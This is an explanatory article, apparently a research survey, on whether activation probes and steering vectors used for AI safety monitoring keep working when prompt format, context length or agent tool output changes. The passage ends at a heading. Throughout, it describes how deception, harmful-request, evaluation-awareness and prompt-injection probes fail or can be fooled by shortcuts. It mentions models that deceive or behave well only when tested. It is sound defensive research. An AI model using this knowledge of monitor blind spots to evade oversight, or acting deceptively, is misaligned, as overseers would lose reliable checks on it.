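# Do activation probes and steering vectors survive changes in prompt format and context?

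## Probes, steering vectors and the formats they meet

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict something about the text, for example whether a user wants help with a crime or whether the model's own answer is deceptive. A steering vector is something an operator adds to the same internal state while the model runs to shift its behaviour, for example towards more honesty or fewer refusals. AI safety researchers study both because they let them inspect a model and partly control it without having to trust what it says.

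Researchers build probes and steering vectors from a limited set of examples, which tend to be short and similar, such as one-sentence requests or multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. The models are then used for chats with many turns, documents as long as several books, and software that gives them web pages and program output to read. A tool built from multiple-choice questions may not work in these settings, and whether it does depends a good deal on how "work" is defined.

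The methods are fairly new. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes on image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without altering it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the broader programme of reading and controlling concepts such as honesty and power-seeking through activations. By 2025, researchers were regularly probing for deception. The probes in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) distinguished deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy, but only on the larger reasoning models tested, and did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

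Probes appeal to developers largely because they are cheap to run. A company can have a second language model check every request, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds only a little arithmetic because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of comparable performance. However, training probes on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones, which gives developers a reason to stay with short examples.

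### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, where each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

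A layer adds its result to a running total and does not replace what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate:

residual stream after layer L = token embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 activations at every layer. Attention in these models runs backwards, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

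### Building a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If activations had only two entries, with x = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the score would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of 0.82.

To train a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs them through the model and stores the activations at one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones, which pushes p towards 1 for the harmful examples and towards 0 for the harmless ones. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the language model doesn't change. The trained w is a direction in activation space, and the score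 measures how far an activation lies along it.

The researcher must still choose a layer and which tokens to read, and both choices matter. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B after cross-validation. Some probes read a single token, often the last, while others score every token and combine the scores, for example by taking the mean or maximum.

### Building a steering vector

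The usual recipe for a steering vector needs pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. In an example from Braun, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher runs both and records the activation at that letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, then take the difference of means:

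s = mean activation on prompts that show the trait − mean activation on prompts that do not

Steering replaces the model's activation x at the chosen layer with x + λs. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. Tan and colleagues tried values from −1.5 to 1.5. Larger values can degrade the generated text. Early versions of the method used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", whereas Braun averages over 250 pairs for each vector.

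A probe's weights and a difference of means both give a direction, but the two directions can differ. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression is fitted to find the direction that best separates them. An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that steering will work well at the same layer. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied whether a small Qwen3 model leans towards short-term or long-term options. Their probe was most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26.

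### One question in four forms

A probe for harmful requests might be trained on bare sentences like "How do I get into a router without the password?" The same words can reach a model in several ways.

| Form | What surrounds the question | Last token before the model responds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing | The question mark |
| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn; afterwards, markers that close it and open the assistant's turn | A line break after the assistant's role label |
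| Long document | The same markers, plus pages of other text before the question, after it or on both sides | The same line break, perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens away from the question |
| Tool result in an agent scaffold | System instructions, the user's actual task, the model's call to a tool, then the rest of the web page or e-mail that the tool returned | The end of the markers that open the model's next turn |

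An agent scaffold is software that lets a model work in many steps, calling tools and reading their output. The line break in the second row comes from the Qwen3 template; other models use different markers.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so added text can affect only the activations that come after it. A chat template puts markers before the question, which can shift the activations on the question's words even though the words are the same. A document placed before the question can alter all of those activations, while one placed after it leaves them exactly as they were in the short chat. In either case, a probe that reads the last token gets a different kind of input, because that token is now part of the template and its only information about the question comes through attention.

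Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran into this problem in their own pipeline. They first read activations at the line break that ends the template, a token that is the same in every prompt. When they kept the same prompts but read from the last token of the answer text instead, the accuracy of their best probe rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length of their steering vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30. The probe had worked reasonably well at the wrong position, but they judged the vector from that position to be little more than noise.

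The template can also change the model's behaviour. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares models with and without the chat template, and links the template's effect on how a model talks about itself to a direction that can be used to reproduce the effect through steering. Tan and colleagues vary the format more mildly, by replacing the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) or adding an instruction before the user's question.

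Tool results also make the meaning of the label unclear. A request inside a web page does not come from the user, and may be a quotation or a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted for the agent to follow. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reads a model's activations just after a planted instruction arrives and tries to predict whether the agent will carry it out. This is different from predicting whether the request is harmful, even when the wording is the same.

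### Measuring a probe

A probe produces a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when that score is above a threshold. At a given threshold, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and recall is the share of harmful cases that do.

Researchers more often report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gao stresses that this definition uses no threshold.

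Suppose the router probe scores 25 requests. The five harmful ones score 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70. Of the 20 harmless ones, 18 score between 0.20 and 0.50, but two, from people teaching a security course, score 0.90 and 0.85. The harmful request scores higher in 90 of the 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so AUROC is 0.90.

| Case | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
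|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original format, lenient threshold | 0.65 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0.90 |
| Original format, strict threshold | 0.87 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.90 |
| New format, every score 0.15 lower | 0.65 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.90 |

The monitor is excellent if its operator can accept a 10% false-alarm rate, but useless if the limit is 5%, because the highest-scoring harmless requests score above every harmful one. The stricter limit is more realistic for many services, since even a 5% rate means 50,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million harmless requests.

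Published results show the same gap between AUROC and detection at low false positive rates. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases in their tests. Their best language-model monitor caught 55%, so the problem is not limited to probes. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the positive transcripts at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. In Gao's study, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, but a complete miss is hard to explain by sample size alone.

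### Three questions about a change of format

A probe may do badly in a new format for at least three reasons, and experiments do not all test the same one.

To test whether information is still in the activations after a change, a researcher can train a new probe with examples from the new setting. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model is given a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit, trained only on ally conversations, scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the first probe could have learned to detect either one. A failing probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. However,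 the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the result may not carry over to facts that a model has to infer.

Applying a frozen probe or steering vector to new prompts tests whether the old direction still reads the information or still moves the behaviour. This is closer to deployment than refitting is, because a developer ships one set of weights. Frozen and refitted probes can give opposite impressions. Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B in 14 ways and refitted a probe on ally conversations each time. The refitted probes' AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had scored perfectly on ally conversations. Unless the new examples separate the property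 of interest from properties that could be mistaken for it, refitting is therefore not a fair test of whether the information survives.

An old threshold can fail in a new format even when the probe's ranking is intact. In the last row of the table above, AUROC is unchanged, but the monitor now misses every harmful request and still wrongly flags the same two teachers. Steering has a similar problem with the multiplier λ, because a strength that suits short questions may be too weak in another format, or strong enough to damage the text.

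Each problem also needs a different remedy. If a layer no longer contains the information, retraining the probe on that layer won't help, and the developer has to probe a different layer or use a text monitor, which judges only the visible transcript. If the direction has changed, the developer needs new labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests, and real harmful ones are usually scarce. If the scores have only shifted, a batch of harmless examples in the new format can be enough to reset the false positive rate, but the developer can't use them to measure how many harmful requests the probe then misses.

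## What theory says can go wrong when the format changes

A probe scores each token as w · x + b, where x is the token's activation vector and the weights w and constant b are fixed after training. A new format can therefore harm the probe only by changing the activations or the number of token scores it combines. This allows only a few kinds of failure, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how each would appear in test results.

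### Every score moves by the same amount

Suppose a deception probe gives honest answers an average score of −1 and deceptive answers an average of +1. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe flags any answer that scores above 0. An honest answer is falsely flagged if it scores more than two standard deviations above the honest average, which happens 2.3% of the time.

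If a new chat template adds the same vector d to every activation, each score becomes w · (x + d) + b, which is the old score plus w · d. When w · d is +1.5, honest answers average +0.5 and the probe raises a false alarm on 84% of them. When w · d is −1.5, false alarms practically disappear, but recall falls from 97.7% to 16%.

AUROC doesn't register any of this. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the standard formula for bell-shaped scores:

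AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Here SNR is 2 / 0.5 = 4, so AUROC is about 0.998 both before and after the shift.

How much a given shift hurts depends on how many cases score near the threshold. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) shows for image classifiers that an upward shift flips exactly those cases whose scores were below the threshold by less than the shift. In the example, 82% of honest answers scored between −1.5 and 0. The same shift could leave a probe's classifications unchanged if no scores were near its threshold.

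*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real probe across 20 subject domains. AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. However, a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false-positive rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. A change in the spread of the scores could also have caused the higher rates.

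A developer can find an offset by running the same honest prompts in both formats and comparing the average scores. Subtracting the difference from scores in the new format makes the original threshold usable again. *NEO* (2025) does something similar for image models, by re-centring their internal representations after the input data change. The two sets being compared must have the same mix of honest and deceptive answers. If half the training examples were deceptive but nearly all live traffic is honest, re-centring the traffic on the training average would centre the honest answers' scores on 0, and half of them would raise an alarm.

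### The direction turns

A format can also change the direction in which honest and deceptive activations differ. The probe still measures along the old one. If the two groups form equally large, round clouds and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, the distance between the averages shrinks to cos θ of what it was, while the spread stays the same. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives this rule. Applied to the same deception probe, with no offset, it gives:

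| Angle | Distance between averages | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.993 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.921 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | −1.00 | 0.079 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Past 90° the probe ranks honest answers above deceptive ones. No new threshold can repair that.

Small turns do little damage in the table, and they did little in Tsatsos's experiments, which changed the model and kept the format fixed. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on a base model and reused it on two later models trained from that one. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the models trained to imitate a reasoning model, the probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than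 the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicted.

The likely reason is that a probe can't detect movement at right angles to w. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the directions that a set of probes can't detect its "probe-invisible subspace". If the activations rotate partly into those directions, the measured angle overstates the damage to the probe.

The angle can also mislead the other way, because real activations rarely vary by the same amount in every direction. Suppose the best probe in a new format reads one entry of the activation, where the two classes' averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5. A second entry is unrelated to deception but has a standard deviation of 10. A probe from the old format that is only 10° away from the best one picks up enough of that variation to lower AUROC from 0.998 to 0.78. If the second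 entry didn't vary at all, an old probe 60° away would still reach 0.998.

Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the angle by the covariance of the new data, which amounts to taking the correlation between the two probes' scores. Across three models and 24 datasets, the R² between their measure and AUROC was at least 0.93 in every condition, while the R² for the plain angle fell as low as 0.06. However, calculating their measure requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new setting, and anyone who has such data can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

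A more useful test is to compare the frozen probe with one refitted in the new format. If only the refitted probe does well on held-out examples, the information can still be decoded, but not with the old direction.

### Long prompts change the combined score

If a monitor averages scores across tokens, a longer prompt can change the result even when every token keeps its score. Suppose 50 tokens describe an attack and score +2 each, while every other token scores −0.1. The mean is (50 × 2 − 150 × 0.1) / 200 = +0.43 in a 200-token prompt, but −0.10 in a 100,000-token prompt. With a threshold of 0, the monitor misses the attack once the prompt is longer than 1,050 tokens.

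Taking the maximum avoids this, since the highest score is still +2, but it gives harmless text more chances to raise an alarm. If each harmless token has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 100,000. Getting back to 1% on the longer prompt requires lowering p to about 1 in 10 million. If token scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above the harmless average. The probe might still detect strong signals at that threshold, but it would miss weak ones.

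This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that false alarms on different tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their false alarms probably cluster. The same problem arises with watermarks, hidden statistical marks in generated text, when a detector runs many checks. *ByteMark* (2026) explains that extra checks don't raise the overall false-alarm rate if they all fail together, but raise it by the full amount if they fail independently. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), 16,136 overlapping windows behaved like only 828 to 852 independent tests. If tokens overlapped to the same degree, the 63% would drop to about 5%, but the formula alone doesn't give the right figure for a probe.

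Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. They tried one compromise between the mean and the maximum, averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. With this method, the 50 attack tokens would still give +2 at any prompt length, while a single stray token at +5 would give only about +0.4.

A developer can isolate the effect of aggregation by placing filler text after a harmful passage, which leaves the passage's token scores unchanged. Filler before the passage wouldn't isolate it, because it could change those scores. If the probe uses the maximum token score, the developer should also plot the share of harmless documents flagged against their length.

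### The probe learned the format

Probes can also fail when format correlates with the label in the training data. Suppose a researcher takes all the harmful examples from chat logs and all the harmless ones from plain text. Let each activation have a content entry, which is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and a format entry, which is +5 for chat and −5 for plain text. Either entry alone separates the training data perfectly.

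Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights. With a very light penalty, it settles on the direction of the smallest weights that score every harmful example at least +1 and every harmless one at most −1. Here those weights are 1/26 for content and 5/26 for format. Using content alone would need a weight of 1, which costs 26 times as much under the penalty. The scores are then:

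| Request | Format | Score | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Chat | +1.00 | Yes |
| Harmless | Plain text | −1.00 | Yes |
| Harmful | Plain text | −0.92 | No |
| Harmless | Chat | +0.92 | No |

The probe classifies every training example correctly but gets both new combinations wrong, so its AUROC is 0 if only the new combinations occur. Jayabahu's probe for a secret bit failed in much the same way, with an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with a rival. If every request is in chat format, the result looks like an offset, because all requests score above 0 and the monitor flags them all. The remaining gap of 0.08 between harmful and harmless requests still allows them to be ranked correctly here, but a little noise would obscure it.

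*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty generally favours directions in which the data vary a lot. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a classifier can put weight on a correlated feature even when the true features fully predict the label.

A probe can learn to rely on a shortcut that doesn't always match the label in training. In one simulation, Holstege and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples and 50% of test examples, and added many columns of noise. Ordinary logistic regression used the shortcut for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. This got easier with more noise columns, which is a bad sign for probes that read thousands of entries and train on a few hundred prompts.

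Their remedy, whitening, rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. It made the simulated classifier almost perfect when there were fewer noise columns than examples, and it still helped a lot when there were more. It can't help in the chat-log example, because format and label always change together there and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

A test can expose a shortcut by covering all four rows of the table, with the same requests in both formats. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses a version of this test with several levels. The setting predicts the label in the training data, and the test data weaken, remove or reverse that link. The proportion of positive labels stays fixed, so a change in that proportion can't explain the result.

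### Steering from a different starting point

A fixed steering vector assumes that a trait lies in the same direction from every starting point. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work out what should happen if that is true. They describe the model's tendency to show a trait by its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of showing it:

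log odds = aλ + b + γN^(1 − α)

λ is the steering strength, b is the model's initial tendency, and N is the number of examples of the trait in the prompt. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples count, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The vector adds the same amount, aλ, whatever the prompt.

The same shift in log odds can still affect behaviour differently, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 2% to 13%, but one of 27% to 73%. Context can also outweigh the vector. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model reaches even odds after 16 examples, and a vector that subtracts 2 from the log odds only delays this to 36 examples.

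The formula predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour at held-out steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98 over five sets of questions. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, and the pattern did not hold at very large strengths.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but let the directions overlap, as they must when there are more concepts than dimensions. A vector for one trait then also affects others, and the result depends on the mix of concepts already present in the prompt. They argue that nobody can recover this mix from the difference between two activations, so the effect on a single prompt is unpredictable even though the average effect may be predictable.

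The trait may not follow a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies image generators, treats steering with a fixed vector as the special case where the path is straight. On a curved path, the right vector to add depends on the starting point. For example, if a trait runs around a circle of radius 1, a quarter turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires adding (−1, +1). The next quarter turn, from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), requires adding (−1, −1). Adding the first vector again would instead lead to (−1, 2), far outside the circle.

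In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such curvature in language models by dividing the length of the shortest path along the activations by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between traits. But they measured the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates of a second network, where stretching can raise the ratio even without curvature, so this is weak evidence of curvature.

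A direct test is to apply one frozen vector at several strengths to individual prompts in both formats and plot the log odds against strength. Parallel straight lines would support a single direction. Comparing the vector with one built in the new format is less informative, because Braun found that different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

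### What the formulas leave open

Theory doesn't supply the numbers that go into these formulas. How far a chat template moves activations along w, or how much weight a probe gives to format, depends on the model, the layer and the training data. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) derives general bounds on the false-positive and false-negative rates of a detector of machine-written text, and these bounds loosen as the distribution shift grows. They limit how large the error can be but don't identify what causes it.

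Test results can also be ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other deception datasets. It scored AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, while probes trained on each dataset scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained information about deception, but the first probe's lower scores don't show whether the direction for deception had turned or the probe had learned a shortcut.

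Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to between 8 and 15 directions, on average, out of the 100 in which the role-play activations varied most. In the two hardest cases, the restricted probe came close to the probes trained on the new data. Its weights still came only from role-play, so the role-play data must have contained a direction for deception that works elsewhere. This makes a shortcut the better explanation, although they needed labels from the new datasets to choose the directions. Settling the question requires data in which wording, format and label vary separately.

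## Controlled tests of whether probes read meaning or wording

Researchers can test whether a probe for harmful requests relies on a shortcut in the wording by changing either the meaning or the wording of a request while keeping the other the same.

### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training, and to between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench, a similar collection. The largest drop was 99.4 percentage points.

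A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, correctly classified 84% to 100% of prompts in the familiar data, and usually more than 95%. A probe's high accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm, although the classifier's success doesn't prove that the probe uses the same words.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of these "cleaned" versions, depending on the model and datasets. Even for the prompts they no longer flagged, the probes may have been responding to wording rather than meaning, since cleaning also removes alarming words.

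Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to break up the sentence patterns. The probes correctly classified 83–100% of the paraphrased prompts as harmless, up from 21–37% before paraphrasing. The researchers conclude that the probes had relied on how instructions were phrased. That is plausible, but the high scores don't show that the probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts once the patterns were gone. The harmful originals were never paraphrased, and a probe that classifies most unfamiliar text as harmless, as these probes did with HarmBench, would score just as well.

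The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. A general tendency to call unfamiliar text harmless is unlikely to explain this result, because it would have produced few false alarms. Alarming words are the likely cause, though many of the questions also resemble harmful training prompts in form.

### What the fall in accuracy leaves open

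HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is recall at the threshold learned in training. Accuracy could be low because the probe's scores shifted relative to that threshold or because the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly, an unseen dataset of instructions, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. If the harmful prompts still ranked above the harmless ones, any threshold would catch at least as large a share of the harmful prompts. A uniform offset is therefore not the whole explanation. In the most extreme case, the probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench, so its AUROC for the two sets was at most 0.898 and may have been much lower. The published accuracies aren't enough to determine how much of the ranking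 survived.

The narrow training data may also have made the problem worse. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could separate the two datasets by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss most of AdvBench, where the harmful requests are commands. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut, but training on only one dataset per class would not have discouraged it.

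Most of the probes read the last token at the last layer. Changing the layer made little difference. On AdvBench, probes at the first, middle and last layers caught 23% to 46% of the harmful requests. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network didn't help much with the cleaned prompts either. The choice of layer or classifier is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results, but these checks don't show how a probe that reads every token would have done.

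The models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and for at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The models could evidently work out the answer, even if it wasn't available at the token the probes read. However, this test didn't include the cleaned prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same patterns would also mislead the models.

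### Rewording with a newly trained probe

Rewording can also make information harder to recover from the activations, in which case a better training set may not be enough. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using true and false statements on ten models. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text each time, so their results can't be explained by a direction fitted only to the original wording.

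The probes for Llama 3.1 8B initially had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements. Haller and colleagues used how predictable the text was to the model as a measure of how similar it was to the training data, and the probes' AUROC fell as the text became less predictable. Non-linear probes and the model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse. The decline persisted on multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

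This suggests that unusual wording can weaken the model's representation of whether a statement is true. But part of the decline could come from edits that obscured a statement's meaning, since heavy typos can make a name unrecognisable and machine translation can introduce mistakes.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. A direction for honesty scored an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on familiar data, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Scores were about as low after replacing individual words as after translating the questions into another language and back. If wording were the main problem, replacing individual words should have lowered the score less, because it changes the text less. The questions were also new, so only a score on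 their original wording would show how much the paraphrasing mattered.

### Separating the format from the purpose

Some researchers use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages to chatbots, so a probe can succeed by recognising multiple-choice questions.

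Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separates meaning from wording with four groups of prompts. The first two, benchmark questions and real user messages, are the usual contrast. The third is opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which are tests in a casual format. The fourth is user messages that another model rewrote as benchmark questions. The standard probe for Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on the first two groups, while the "paired" probe was trained on all four.

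| Prompts | Format | Purpose | Standard probe: classified as a test | Paired probe: classified as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Casual | Test | 0% | 100% |
| User messages | Casual | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten user messages | Benchmark | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe averages 99.4% accuracy on the two groups it was trained on. Over all four groups, its average falls to 51%, about what a probe would get by detecting the format and ignoring the purpose. The paired probe averages 98%.

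Devbunova also checked whether length, formal tone or leaked answers could explain the result, but the benchmark layout itself seems to have been responsible. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the user messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so the main comparison used samples of matching length. When user messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone without a benchmark layout, almost none were classified as tests. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, but removing the answers raised the share classified as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

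The standard probe's failure is therefore convincing, at least for this model. The paired probe's success is less convincing, because its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. All the casual test prompts came from one dialogue benchmark and were shorter than the others. The probe could have responded to features of that benchmark, or to the short lines, without detecting that anyone was testing the model. Casual test prompts from a different source would be a better check.

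### Matched training examples in other tasks

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested matched training data for probes for detecting prompt injections in the text a tool returns. They used six models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The standard training data contrast the moment an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation, which also differ in position and length. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

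They added two kinds of harmless example to remove these shortcuts. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives median false-alarm rates at the default threshold for new tasks in applications the probes had seen during training.

| Added to the standard training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
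|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Harmless moments from other points in conversations | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Extra harmless data from other points in the conversation helped much less than clean twins did, so the gain came mostly from matching the examples. Each addition worked mainly against the shortcut it was designed to remove. A text-only classifier showed the same pattern, flagging 4% of look-alikes instead of 81% when trained on the full matched set. The shortcuts came from the training data, and using activations didn't prevent them.

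The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. The probe trained on the full matched set still raised few false alarms there, flagging 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes. But it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Its AUROC for attacks against their clean twins was 0.92, barely above the standard probe's 0.90. Most of the change at the default threshold therefore came from the probe raising fewer alarms overall, not from better ranking of attacks above clean twins.

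Tsatsos found a similar limit with matched vocabulary. XSTest pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a process and killing a person. Probes trained on these pairs reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of question they hadn't seen, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes were clearly detecting more than individual words. But on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

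Even when prompts are well matched, a probe can detect something other than what it is meant to measure. Jayabahu examined probes trained to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. The probes could still tell the instructions apart when the model's reply was replaced with text that gave no answer, and so contained no lie. A high score on this task therefore shows that a probe can detect the instruction, but not that it can detect lying. Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of both are available.

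### Why the high-stakes probes transferred better

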